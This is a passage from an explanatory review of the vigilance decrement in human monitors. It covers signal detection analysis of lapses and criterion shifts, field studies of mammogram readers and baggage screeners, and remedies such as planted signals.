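The error fell, so participants became slightly better at telling attacks from normal activity. One sentence in the discussion describes the error as rising, but this contradicts the results. The average of four readings has a standard deviation of 10 before human error is included. With the estimated error added, d′ for the displays people attended to is about 1.51 early in the watch and 1.56 late.

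Hits fell by about one percentage point and false alarms by slightly less, and the data are compatible with no change in either. To estimate each mechanism's contribution, the researchers let some quantities in the model change and held the others at their averages. The smaller error alone would have raised hits by about 1.0 point, while the changes in lapses and guesses alone would have lowered them by 1.4 points. Someone looking only at hits and false alarms would have seen little sign of these changes.

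The researchers offer two reasons why the criterion did not rise. The instructions told participants that normal readings were usually below 500 and malicious ones above it, so they did not have to work out a sensible cut-off during the watch. A number is also easier to remember than the look of a gap between two dots.

The fall in error is less certain than the rise in lapses. When the researchers compared the two halves of the watch instead of its first and last thirds, the Bayes factor for lower error dropped to 1.08, which is almost no evidence either way, while the evidence for more lapses remained strong. Error may have fallen because participants improved with practice, or because they at first used only one or two of the four numbers on each display and gradually learned to use them all.

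In the model, participants press the space bar on 70 per cent of early lapses. This guess rate is surprisingly high, because someone who is daydreaming would normally do nothing. Some of these presses may have been late responses to the previous display. The average correct response took about 0.8 seconds, and the experiment counted any press after 1.5 seconds as a response to the next set of numbers. A late press would be unrelated to the numbers on the screen, so it would count in the model as a guess during a lapse. The lapse rate in such models is therefore the share of responses that do not depend on the stimulus, and wandering attention is only one possible cause.

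The average lapse rate of about 6 per cent matches the figure from an earlier study, in which people said they were off task 6.09 per cent of the times researchers asked. The match is encouraging, though the tasks and the people were different.

### Requiring a response to every event

Another way to find lapses is to have the monitor respond to every event, so that a missing response no longer counts as a judgement. Skinner and Giesbrecht proposed measuring d′ and c with a task in which people look for images that stay on the screen slightly longer than the rest. They noted that the task produces few false alarms and suggested increasing them with instructions, rewards or more frequent signals. Their proposal relies on hits and false alarms, so lapses could distort the result.

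Two conference reports from their laboratory differ on sensitivity. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, had 56 people respond only to the longer images, which made up 10, 15 or 20 per cent of images. Over time, d′ fell and the criterion rose. In the 2026 experiment, Skinner and colleagues had participants judge every image as short or long. The criterion rose again, but d′ showed no significant change.

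The published slopes suggest a reason for the difference. In the 2025 experiment, d′ fell by 0.093 per unit of time and c rose by 0.052, which implies that z(H) fell by 0.099 and z(F) by only 0.006. False alarms hardly changed, as happens when they are already close to zero, so the apparent loss of sensitivity may not be real. In the 2026 experiment, z(H) fell by 0.079 and z(F) by 0.056. Both rates could fall, and the result looks much more like a change of criterion.

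The 2026 result does not prove that sensitivity stayed the same. The estimated slope for d′ was −0.022 with a standard error of 0.020, so the data are compatible with a decline of 0.06 per unit of time, compared with a rise of 0.068 in the criterion.

Participants also failed to respond to more images as time went on, but Skinner and colleagues report that these omissions did not drive the shift in the criterion. The data on signals support this because participants gave fewer "long" responses and more "short" ones to the long images, and omissions alone could not have increased the number of "short" responses.

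However, people can press a key without paying attention. Since 90 per cent of the images were short, a participant whose mind had wandered might have kept pressing "short" out of habit. Such a lapse would look like a deliberate judgement, and frequent lapses would look like a higher criterion. Counting omissions detects only the lapses in which the person stops responding. Including a few very long images would help detect the others, because an attentive participant would hardly ever call them short.

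### How much of the fall each change explains

Gyles and colleagues review the earlier psychometric-function studies and conclude that the stricter criterion accounts for most of the fall in detections. They add that any loss of sensitivity may have only a small effect on detections. In the numerical task, where the criterion did not change, lapses and guesses lowered the hit rate by a little over one percentage point.

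These proportions depend on how obvious the signals are, so they will not apply to every job. In the invented dot example, raising the cut-off by half a millimetre lowers the observer's hit rate on 11 mm gaps by 19 percentage points, while a lapse rate of 15 per cent lowers it by 10. On 12 mm gaps, the higher cut-off lowers the hit rate by 9 points and the lapses lower it by 14. On 14 mm gaps, the higher cut-off makes almost no difference, while the lapses lower the hit rate by 15 points.

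To measure the slope of the curve, experimenters who use the dot task need many gaps close to the standard, where the criterion matters most. The heart-rate technician's signals are more like the 14 mm gaps, so lapses probably explain nearly all of any fall in her detections.

Once an organisation has a curve for each period, it can calculate how much each quantity contributes to the fall in hit rate for its own signals. It changes one quantity at a time from its early value to its late one, keeps the rest at their early values and works out the expected hit rate. The separate effects may not add up to the whole fall. In the dot example, the higher cut-off and the lapses together lower the hit rate for 11 mm gaps by about 27 points, rather than the 29 obtained by adding their separate effects, because the observer would not have reported some of the gaps she misses during lapses anyway.

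### What short online experiments leave open

Most of these experiments lasted 20 minutes or less, and the numerical task lasted 12. That is long enough to produce a decrement but too short to test whether sensitivity falls in the second half-hour or the fifth hour of a watch. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* and the numerical study both present their results as evidence against resource theory. A defender of the theory could reply that participants' mental resources had not yet run low, although researchers who support it have often relied on short tasks themselves. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) criticises the theory for being "at best a qualitative and vague model". Because the theory does not specify when the loss of sensitivity should appear, it is hard to refute with a watch of any length.

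Comparing the first four minutes with the last four also misses any change within the first block. Gyles and colleagues chose short blocks to limit this problem, because earlier work had found a decrement in under five minutes.

Signals were also frequent in the numerical task, where one display in five was a signal and participants saw about eight signals a minute. Gyles and colleagues contrast their small effect with a 2019 experiment in which at most 2 per cent of events were signals and the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the signal rate may not fully explain the contrast. But a monitor who responds several times a minute has less opportunity to lose attention than one who waits an hour for a signal, and both lapses and the rise in the criterion could be much larger when signals are rare.

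Claypoole and colleagues point out that researchers running online experiments cannot know whether someone is taking part in bed or during a lecture, and that participants' screens differ. Differences between screens should not by themselves cause performance to change over the course of the watch. Distractions at home could, and they might make lapses more common than in a control room.

The rule for excluding participants could have hidden a loss of sensitivity. In the numerical study, the researchers removed 20 of the 200 people because their d′ was below 0.25 in at least one of the three blocks, which might have meant they had misunderstood the task. The rule would also have removed anyone who started well but could no longer tell attacks from normal activity in the last four minutes, and anyone who had almost completely stopped paying attention. Applying it only to the practice session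 or the first block would have kept these people in the analysis.

Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to reject losses of sensitivity in all vigilance tasks. They recommend repeating the older comparisons between kinds of task with methods that avoid false losses. The continuous clock would be a good task to start with, since it produced the clearest losses in the 1960s. Testing it with pauses of several lengths, including some that no attentive observer could miss, would show how much of the fall was due to lapses of attention.

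## Testing whether the laboratory pattern holds at work

Breast screening readers and airport baggage screeners search all day for rare signals, and their employers record every decision. These records show that trained people usually become more reluctant to report as a session goes on, as they do in the laboratory. Their hit rate falls much less than it does in the laboratory, and in some studies it does not clearly fall at all. Studies of people who supervise automation found worse results, but they used simulators and provide less evidence about the cause.

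### Breast screening in England

In the English programme, two specialists examine each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and each decides whether to recall her for more tests. Recalling a woman who has cancer is a hit, and recalling one who does not is a false alarm.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, ran a randomised trial with 360 readers at 46 centres and nearly 1.2 million women. Readers worked through batches with a median of 35 women. In the control group, both readers examined a batch in the same order, so any decrement would affect the same women twice. In the other group, one reader worked backwards, so the women one reader saw last were those the other saw first. If readers miss more cancers late in a batch, pairs reading in opposite orders should find more cancers.

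Screening found cancer in about the same share of women whether the orders were opposite (0.88 per cent) or the same (0.87 per cent). The researchers had designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, so a gain of that size is unlikely.

This was a test of a remedy, which can fail even if the problem is real. A further analysis of individual readers tested for the problem more directly. The odds that the first reader detected a cancer were almost the same for the 40th woman in a batch as for the first, while the recall rate fell from 6.4 to 4.6 per cent. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, had earlier found a hint of this at a single centre, where seven readers recalled more women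 in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

The trial counted only the cancers that screening found, so a woman whose cancer both readers missed counted as healthy. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) added cancers diagnosed from symptoms within three years to the trial's data. Among about 1.07 million women, screening had found 8,761 cancers and another 2,046 appeared later. They also joined batches that a reader had examined without a 20-minute break, which let them follow readers through 200 women in a row. At the median pace of 36 seconds per woman, that takes two hours.

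Readers recalled 4.66 per cent of women at the start of a session, 3.99 per cent at the 40th woman and 3.24 per cent at the 200th. Their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds at the start to 55 at the end. The share of cancers they detected did not change significantly. Sensitivity (d′) stayed about level, and the response criterion rose.

When two readers worked through the same list of women in opposite directions, both recalled fewer women as they went on. Differences between the women, such as healthier women being listed last, therefore cannot explain the decline.

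The evidence that hits held steady is stronger for the first half-hour than for the second hour. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five extra women, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. The lower limit would mean a fall in the odds of about 5 per cent over 40 women and, if the trend is constant, about 21 per cent over 200. The results are compatible with no loss, but also with quite a large one late in a long session.

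If the criterion rose, the hit rate should fall slightly. In the first session of the day, the false-alarm rate fell from 4.7 per cent in the first 30 cases to 3.5 per cent after the 90th. If the two curves are equally wide, the same shift would lower a hit rate of 80 per cent to about 76 per cent. An analyst would need about 1,650 cancers in each period to detect that fall reliably, and the latest positions may not have contained that many. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest another explanation, that English readers recall many women with only slight signs of cancer, so a stricter cut-off spares mostly healthy women.

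### The small loss of hits in Norway

A Norwegian study, *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021), did find a fall in hits. It analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists between 2012 and 2018. Each radiologist gave each breast a score from 1 to 5 for suspicion of cancer, and a score of 2 or more counted as a report. The rates in the table come from the study's statistical model, and I calculated d′ and c from them with the usual formulas.

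| Position in the session | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th woman | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 60th woman | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| 150th woman | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.82 | 0.33 |
| 300th woman | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

The radiologists' decline is almost exactly like Ann's. Their criterion more than doubled and their d′ hardly changed. Lapses cannot be the main cause, because hits fell by only 7 per cent between the 10th and the 300th woman, while false alarms fell by 38 per cent.

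The true loss of hits may have been larger. Backmann and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had found it, so a cancer that both missed was recorded as a correct rejection. Since the two normally read in the same order, both would have been most reluctant to flag a cancer when reading the same women's scans.

The order of the cases was also not entirely random. Radiologists could sort them, and it seems that a colleague who noticed something suspicious sometimes alerted the next reader, who then read that woman's case first. The first three positions in a session had 7.2 true positives per 1,000 readings, compared with 3.8 after the 66th position. The researchers left the first three positions out of their model, but the practice may have affected a few later ones.

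Whether this change is harmful depends on how a programme weighs false alarms against missed cancers. At the 150th woman, a radiologist wrongly marked about 11 fewer women per 1,000 as suspicious than at the 10th, and correctly marked 0.3 fewer. In England's programme, which screens two million women a year, the difference in recall rates between the start and end of a long session would come to 28,400 recalls a year.

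Radiologists in both countries also read faster as they went on. Backmann and colleagues estimate that the extra speed accounted for 17 per cent of the fall in true positives. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues apply a model of visual search to their own data that combines the two changes. In this model, the reader inspects one suspicious area after another, judges each against a criterion, and stops when the search has lasted long enough. Late in a session, the modelled reader demands more evidence and stops sooner. Stopping sooner resembles a lapse that covers only part of the image, because a cancer in an area the reader never reached has no effect on the decision.

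The decline in recall is hard to explain if observers report fewer signals because they learn how rare signals are. English readers examine at least 5,000 women a year, so they must already know that cancer is rare. Yet their recall rate rose again after every break, to about 5 per cent after a night's rest and 4.7 per cent after a pause of 20 minutes or more.

### An hour of simulated baggage screening

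European rules limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, a limit that probably derives from laboratory research on vigilance. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) includes an experiment that Buser published with Sterchi and Schwaninger in 2020, which tested what happens when screeners continue for an hour.

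Seventy-one professional screeners completed the hour-long screening task twice, a few weeks apart. An eighth of the bags contained a gun, knife or bomb in one session, and half did in the other. One group rested for 10 minutes after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked without breaks.

Sensitivity did not fall in either group, and it rose slightly after the first 20 minutes. The criterion rose in the session where an eighth of the bags contained a threat and fell in the session where half did, levelling off after about 20 minutes in both. Fatigue would presumably have moved it in the same direction both times, so the screeners were more likely adjusting to the share of threats they saw.

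The researchers had told the screeners that share in advance, but the screeners still took time to adjust, apparently because they had to experience the signal rate for themselves. This makes it less likely that an informed monitor would start a watch with a settled criterion. It may also be why breast screening readers start again from a higher recall rate after a break, if their criterion depends more on the last few dozen cases than on what they know about cancer.

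The experiment could have missed a small drop in hits. In the session with rarer threats, only about 12 of the 96 bags scored per person in each 20-minute period contained a threat. The screeners also received immediate feedback on every bag that contained a threat, and even in that session threats were far more common than real weapons are at an airport.

Buser and her colleagues used d_a, with an estimated slope of 0.65, instead of d′. When threats were rare, d′ was higher and the screeners also answered faster, and they thought it implausible that people should become better and quicker at finding weapons because there were fewer of them. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had found a slope of about 0.6 by instructing security officers to change their criterion.

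If mammograms have a similar slope, such as 0.6, the radiologists' d_a in the Norwegian results falls from 2.64 at the 10th woman to 2.48 at the 300th, a loss of about 6 per cent. The rise in the criterion is still the larger change, but a small loss of sensitivity becomes plausible.

Results were similar in longer sessions. In a four-hour simulation that Ghylin and colleagues ran in 2007, screeners made fewer hits and fewer false alarms and responded faster after the first hour. The sensitivity measure A′ did not change, even though a rising criterion usually lowers it, so there is no sign that screeners lost sensitivity.

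### Planted threats at real airports

Airports already plant images of weapons among real bags, mainly to test and motivate screeners, and they record the responses.

Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed four months of these records from an Australian airport, where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. The hit rate fell only when screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute. Later accounts differ on the size of the fall. Buser puts it at about two percentage points, while *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a drop from 94 to 92 per cent after 20 minutes and to 87 per cent after 30. The system did not record false alarms, so nobody can say whether the screeners became more reluctant to report weapons or less able to recognise them.

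A rate of 5.4 images a minute is well below the 24 events a minute at which, under Parasuraman's rule, sensitivity can decline. This may not be a fair comparison, because one bag contains many objects and the screener has to check several of them against remembered weapons.

Buser and colleagues then ran their own four-month study at an international airport. They asked 22 screeners to work in a quiet room for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to the usual 20. Overall hit rates for planted weapons were nearly identical, at 85.5 and 85.7 per cent.

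Within the longer sessions, the hit rate stayed level when screeners examined a low or average number of bags a minute, but fell when they examined many. For a busy midday session, the published model implies a drop from about 84 per cent at the average time on task to about 81 per cent at one standard deviation above the average. Screeners also rejected fewer bags and decided faster as time went on, whatever the pace.

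The fall in rejections suggests a higher criterion but does not prove it. Some rejected bags might have contained a real banned object, such as a bottle of water, but the records did not show which, so sensitivity could also have fallen.

The design may also have hidden part of any decrement. Screeners could stop when they felt tired, and the average long session lasted only 35 minutes, so the data from the last 20 minutes of the hour come disproportionately from screeners who felt able to continue. The workload measure, bags examined per minute, is also ambiguous because it depends on both the queue and how much the screener hurries. Rushing would raise the measured workload and lower the hit rate.

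The table compares the five screening studies that followed performance within a session. I calculated the signal rates for the English, Norwegian and 2023 airport studies from published counts.

| Study | Signal rate | Longest session | Hits | False alarms | Bias separated from sensitivity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2024 | 1% | 200 women, about 2 hours | No significant change | Fell | Yes |
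| Backmann and colleagues, 2021 | 0.5% | 300 women | Fell slightly | Fell | Not by the researchers, but their figures allow it |
| Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020 | 12.5% or 50% | 60 minutes | No clear change | Fell at 12.5%, rose at 50% | Yes |
| Meuter and Lacherez, 2016 | Planted threats only | 30 minutes | Fell at a fast pace | Not recorded | No |
| Buser and colleagues, 2023 | 2%, planted threats only | 60 minutes | Fell at a fast pace | Not recorded, but rejections fell | No |

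### Supervising automation and automated cars

Supervising automation is more like Mackworth's task. The machine sets the pace, the signal may disappear before anyone notices it, and the supervisor usually does nothing until something goes wrong.

In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people would notice a single failure of an automated system, and found that monitoring got worse during a 30-minute session. A single failure is realistic, since a good machine may fail only once in several months, but each person then provides only one hit or miss, so a hit rate can be calculated only for a group. By the formula used earlier, detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80 to 65 per cent would take about 135 people who met the failure early and another 135 who met it late.

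This kind of experiment also makes it difficult to separate the decrement from over-trust, which can grow while the machine works perfectly. After 25 minutes without an error, a supervisor may miss the failure because her attention has faded or because she has concluded that the machine does not fail. Researchers could separate the two by giving some participants long experience with the reliable machine the day before. If those participants still did well early in the session and badly late in it, growing trust would be a less likely cause.

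Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) studied drivers who supervised a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards. As the drive went on, the drivers detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly to those they did detect. A driver who notices a hazard two seconds late may not be able to avoid it. But slower responses do not identify the cause, because a driver would respond late whether she wanted more evidence, saw the hazard less clearly or had been thinking about something else.

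Response times measure something different in the screening studies. Screeners and radiologists became faster, but their times cover every bag or woman screened, and they clear nearly all of them. A person who has become reluctant to report can clear cases faster and still take longer to respond to a real signal.

More recent work on driving has used active tasks. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, had 123 people follow a target in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes while they also responded to certain symbols and ignored others. Performance declined on only some measures, and the timing of the decline depended on how quickly the symbols appeared. Rann and Almor think that overload, boredom and a choice to put effort elsewhere all contributed. Because their participants had to keep steering, the experiment provides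 little evidence about a driver who only has to watch.

Hemmerich and colleagues point out that vigilance researchers in general have relied too much on hits and reaction times. This is partly unavoidable in studies of automation, because an empty road has no separate non-signals and few supervisors raise enough false alarms for anyone to measure a change.

### Why trained people at work may do better

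Self-pacing is probably the most important difference. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, so a reader who daydreams for ten seconds loses time but can still look again. In Mackworth's experiment, a participant who daydreamed could miss the signal, because the skip was over before they could look back. This difference would explain why baggage screeners detect fewer targets mainly when they work fast, since they have less time to recover from a lapse.

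Readers also have to decide about every woman, so they cannot miss a cancer by failing to respond. In the English study they could also choose when to rest, which protects performance but means that the records contain few decisions by exhausted readers.

**Expertise** may also help. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention evidence that experienced closed-circuit television operators were less prone to the decrement. Experts can also take in much of a mammogram at a glance, so they may lose little by searching for less time. But expertise does not make people immune. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* reports that tiredness may affect radiologists' decisions differently depending on their experience.

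**Varied material** may make the work less tedious than watching a pointer. No two breasts or suitcases look the same, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues say that such variety is known to reduce the decrement. Even so, the protocol for their trial, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes reading mammograms as skilled and pressurised but often not intellectually challenging.

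The effect of **consequences** is harder to assess. A radiologist knows that a missed cancer may kill someone, while a student in an experiment loses nothing by missing a longer line. The higher stakes should make the radiologist try harder, but also make her more willing to report doubtful cases. Even at the end of a long session, readers in English breast screening recalled more than three women for every one who had cancer. They reported so many doubtful cases that their criterion could rise a good deal before they began to miss obvious cancers. However, the wartime radar crews' detection declined despite high stakes.

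Late discovery of errors affects both the monitor and the analyst. A baggage screener learns at once that she has missed a planted knife, but a radiologist may not learn for up to three years that she missed a cancer, if she learns at all. She learns of her false alarms as soon as the further tests come back. If she adjusts her criterion to the errors she hears about, she will raise it. This could explain a gradual rise over months, but not the rise within a single session. Undiscovered misses also inflate the hit rate the analyst calculates. Even the three-year follow-up in the English study could not catch them all, since some women moved abroad and some cancers took longer to appear.

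These differences also affect experiments with professionals. Radiologists perform differently on test sets than in the clinic, and the sets usually contain far more disease than real lists do. According to Backmann and colleagues, earlier experiments with such sets found fewer hits and fewer false alarms late in runs of 60 to 100 chest or bone images, but not in runs of 27 to 50 mammograms. Because the mammogram runs were also shorter, run length rather than image type may explain the difference.

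### Whether the laboratory creates the decrement

In 2013 the psychologist Peter Hancock called the vigilance decrement iatrogenic, the medical term for harm caused by treatment. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues summarise his argument as follows: the decrement is entirely a product of the conditions researchers designed to measure it. Experimenters give people a task they did not choose and have no reason to care about, fix its pace and forbid them to stop. They then attribute the decline in performance to the weakness of human attention.

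The English results partly support him. Detections did not clearly fall across more than a million cases in a job where people set their own pace and care about the outcome. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that predictions from laboratory research were wrong for at least this one task.

The decrement appeared at work before Mackworth published his experiments. A 1944 Royal Air Force report recorded a decline after about 30 minutes in operators searching for submarines and after about 45 minutes in those searching for aircraft. No laboratory task can have produced this decline, but the report is brief and omits the number of operators. A later study of 16 radar operators, with simulated signals mixed into live air traffic, found no decline.

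The rise in the criterion is also hard to attribute to laboratory conditions. It appeared in English and Norwegian clinics among people who did not know their sessions would be studied in this way. In Norway it somewhat reduced the number of hits, and at two airports screeners missed more planted weapons late in a session when the pace was high.

Hancock's argument is more convincing if it concerns the conditions of a task rather than where it is done. An imposed pace, brief signals and long periods with nothing to do are typical of vigilance experiments, but also of some jobs. Sentries and supervisors of automated cars, for example, cannot control when they will have to respond. For such jobs, laboratory findings may be a better guide than those from the breast clinic.

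Few studies have tested whether the laboratory pattern holds at work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database and counted only four from real workplaces. They seem to have missed Meuter and Lacherez's study, but one more would make little difference. Most of what we know about trained people at work comes from studies of images that stay on the screen until someone makes a decision about them.

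## Correcting a shift in response bias

Late in her watch, Ann misses 35 per cent of weapons instead of 20 per cent because she wants more evidence before she stops a bag. Her supervisor could try to restore her earlier criterion with planted signals, feedback, bonuses or new instructions. If any of these works by making her more willing to stop bags, it will also produce more false alarms, so he should first work out whether her early criterion was better than her late one.

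### When a stricter criterion is a mistake

Signal detection theory gives the best criterion as a value of β:

β* = [(1 − p)/p] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm)/(value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

Here p is the signal rate, so the first bracket is the odds against a signal. The second bracket compares the stakes on a non-signal with those on a signal. The monitor should report an event only if the evidence is at least β* times as likely under a signal as under a non-signal. When the two curves are equally wide, the matching criterion is c = ln(β*)/d′.

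Suppose one bag in a thousand contains a weapon, and Ann sees a shape that is ten times as likely to appear in a bag with a weapon as in a harmless one. The odds are still about 100 to 1 against a weapon. Stopping the bag makes sense only if missing a weapon is at least 100 times as bad as stopping a harmless bag.

If the ratio is exactly 100, β* is 9.99 and the best c for Ann's d′ of 2.49 is about 0.93. Her criterion rose from 0.40 to 0.86, so the drift was an improvement. If the ratio is 1,000, the best c is about 0, so she was already too cautious at the start of the watch and the drift did harm.

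The table shows the results for 10,000 bags, ten of which contain weapons. One unit of cost is the cost of one false alarm.

| Criterion | Weapons found | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9 | 1,068 | 1,170 | 2,140 |
| 0.40 (Ann, early) | 8.0 | 500 | 700 | 2,500 |
| 0.86 (Ann, late) | 6.5 | 177 | 530 | 3,680 |
| 0.93 | 6.2 | 150 | 530 | 3,900 |

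Ann's early and late criteria result in the same overall harm when a miss is about 215 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is worse than that, the supervisor has a reason to correct the drift.

Many organisations would struggle to say how much worse a missed weapon is than a false alarm. They can use the formula in reverse to work out the ratio that a monitor's behaviour implies. Ann's early β of 2.7 would be right if a miss were about 370 times as bad as a false alarm, and her late β of 8.5 if it were about 120 times as bad. A manager may find it easier to say which of these ratios is closer to the organisation's view than to come up with one unprompted.

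The best criterion also changes when sensitivity falls. With a ratio of 100, Ben's best c would rise from 0.93 to 1.47 as his d′ fell from 2.49 to 1.57, and he would then find only a quarter of the weapons. A supervisor who wants more detections from Ben should try to restore his sensitivity, because lowering his criterion would add many false alarms for each extra weapon he found.

### Comparing monitors with an ideal observer

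An ideal observer is a hypothetical monitor who knows the signal rate and the payoffs and always uses the best criterion. The engineering psychologist Robert Williges began comparing real monitors with this standard in 1969. If people start a watch with too lenient a criterion, a decline in detections may mean their decisions are improving.

*The role of payoffs and signal ratios in criterion changes* describes a 1971 experiment in which Williges had 48 people watch a glowing panel for an hour and report changes in brightness that lasted longer than usual. He varied the ratio of signals to non-signals and the payoffs. The signal ratio affected hits and false alarms, and hits declined over the hour when signals were less common. Payoffs affected only false alarms, and only when signals were more common.

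An ideal observer would have responded to both the importance of signals and their frequency, since making signals ten times as important has the same effect on β* as making the odds of a signal ten times as high. Williges's participants responded much more to frequency, which is closer to probability matching than to ideal behaviour.

His next experiment, *Manipulating the Response Criterion in Visual Monitoring* (1973), tested a remedy more directly. Another 48 people did a similar task for an hour. One group saw one signal for every nine non-signals throughout, another saw equal numbers of each, and a third began with the 1:9 ratio and ended with equal numbers. In the first group, detections declined and β rose markedly. In the other two, β stayed low and fairly constant.

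If all errors are equally serious, the ideal β is 9 at the 1:9 ratio and 1 when signals and non-signals are equally common. The rise in the first group is therefore what we would expect from people who started too lenient and moved towards the ideal. The third group's results show that more frequent signals can prevent the rise. But these signals were real in the sense that participants had to report all of them, and by the end they made up half of all events, a rate few workplaces could approach.

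### Why people miss rare signals

Since 2005, most research on this problem has come from visual search, where people look for an object in a crowded image that usually stays on the screen until they answer. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants in the group's 2005 experiment missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 per cent when 1 per cent did.

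The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of signals when they are rare. It differs from the vigilance decrement, which is a decline in detection during a watch, because a monitor could miss many rare signals from the first minute and get no worse. The two are related because a monitor who gradually learns that signals are rare will miss more of them as the watch goes on.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a signal rate of 1 to 30 per cent with one of 40 to 60 per cent. The criterion averaged 1.80 standard deviations higher at the low rate, a very large effect. Sensitivity did not differ reliably (0.13 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37).

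The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger shifts than large ones, which can happen when journals are more likely to publish striking results. Caruso and colleagues could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that met their criteria, because the other publications did not report enough data. Most of the low rates were between 2 and 5 per cent, and few were below 1 per cent. The results are therefore less certain for jobs such as breast screening in North America, where *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

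As with the mammogram readers, a higher criterion in these experiments may partly reflect a shorter search. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Telling Ann to report more doubtful shapes will not help her find a knife she did not look at.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes a different cause. In most of its analyses, it attributes much of the effect to mind wandering. It also reports that people whose minds had wandered took longer to decide that no target was present. People usually make that decision faster when signals are rare, so mind wandering is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, a supervisor should check a monitor's lapse rate with obvious planted signals before trying to change the monitor's criterion.

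### Bursts of frequent signals

The low-prevalence effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007. These included having two people search together, forcing searchers to respond more slowly and adding a second kind of target that appeared often. The only remedy that increased the detection of rare targets was a series of short bursts in which half the images contained a target and searchers learned after each answer whether they were right. Outside the bursts, targets were rare and searchers got no feedback.

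The benefit lasted into the ordinary searches that followed, presumably because the bursts led people to overestimate how common targets were. False alarms also increased, as expected if the criterion became more lenient.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several other attempts that failed. Showing searchers which parts of the image they had not yet looked at did not make them search more thoroughly. Dividing each display in half did not help either. Filming the participants improved their detection overall but left the gap between common and rare targets unchanged. Results for having two people examine each image are mixed.

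### Planted signals

A burst takes the monitor away from real work for several minutes. Planted signals spread through the watch avoid this, and they should also lower the monitor's criterion by making signals seem more common. Wilkinson was studying artificial signals as an aid to inspection in 1964.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how many signals an organisation would need to plant. To bring Ann's β from 8.5 back to 2.7, the odds of a signal would have to rise about threefold, which means planting about 21 more weapons in 10,000 bags that already contain ten. This assumes that Ann adjusts like an ideal observer, but she might not notice a change from one weapon in a thousand bags to three. A modest increase may not be enough even when signals are much more common. In a 2025 experiment, Skinner and colleagues raised the share of signals from 10 to 15 or 20 per cent, and the decrement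 remained.

Becker and colleagues tested planted signals with students who searched for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. In their first experiment, 102 students each searched 250 ordinary displays, a tenth of which contained a T, and 50 extra displays with feedback. About half the students saw the extra displays in a burst in the middle of the session. The others saw them scattered throughout, and these scattered displays always contained a T. Students found more of the ordinary Ts with either method than in a session without extra displays, and both methods improved detection by about the same amount.

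In later experiments, planted signals raised the hit rate from 68.7 to 74.4 per cent among 81 students, and from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent among 32 students who watched more crowded displays. The planted signals therefore recovered roughly a fifth of the missed targets. The researchers compared whole sessions and did not test whether the gain changed during a session.

The researchers first interpreted the gain as higher sensitivity because false alarms did not increase. They acknowledge, however, that false alarms were too rare to calculate d′ or the criterion. If a more lenient criterion had produced the whole gain among the 81 students, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would have risen only to about 1.5 per cent, which is less than one extra false alarm per student.

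Eye movements provide better evidence. In the experiment with 32 students, the researchers planted one letter four times as often as the other and recorded where the students looked. The number of letters students looked at before deciding that no target was present hardly changed (16.5 out of 24 without planted signals and 16.8 with them), although it would have risen if planted signals had made them search longer. There was also no clear change in how often students looked straight at a target and missed it, which would have happened less often if they had needed less evidence to identify a target.

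Early in each search, however, students did look more at letters that resembled the frequently planted target. They never looked at the target in 12.5 per cent of the displays that contained one, down from 17.8 per cent. Planted signals can therefore increase detections by directing the search, even if the monitor is no more willing to report a doubtful object. This does not correct a shift in bias, and it helps only with targets that look like the planted ones.

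### Threat image projection and how planted signals fail

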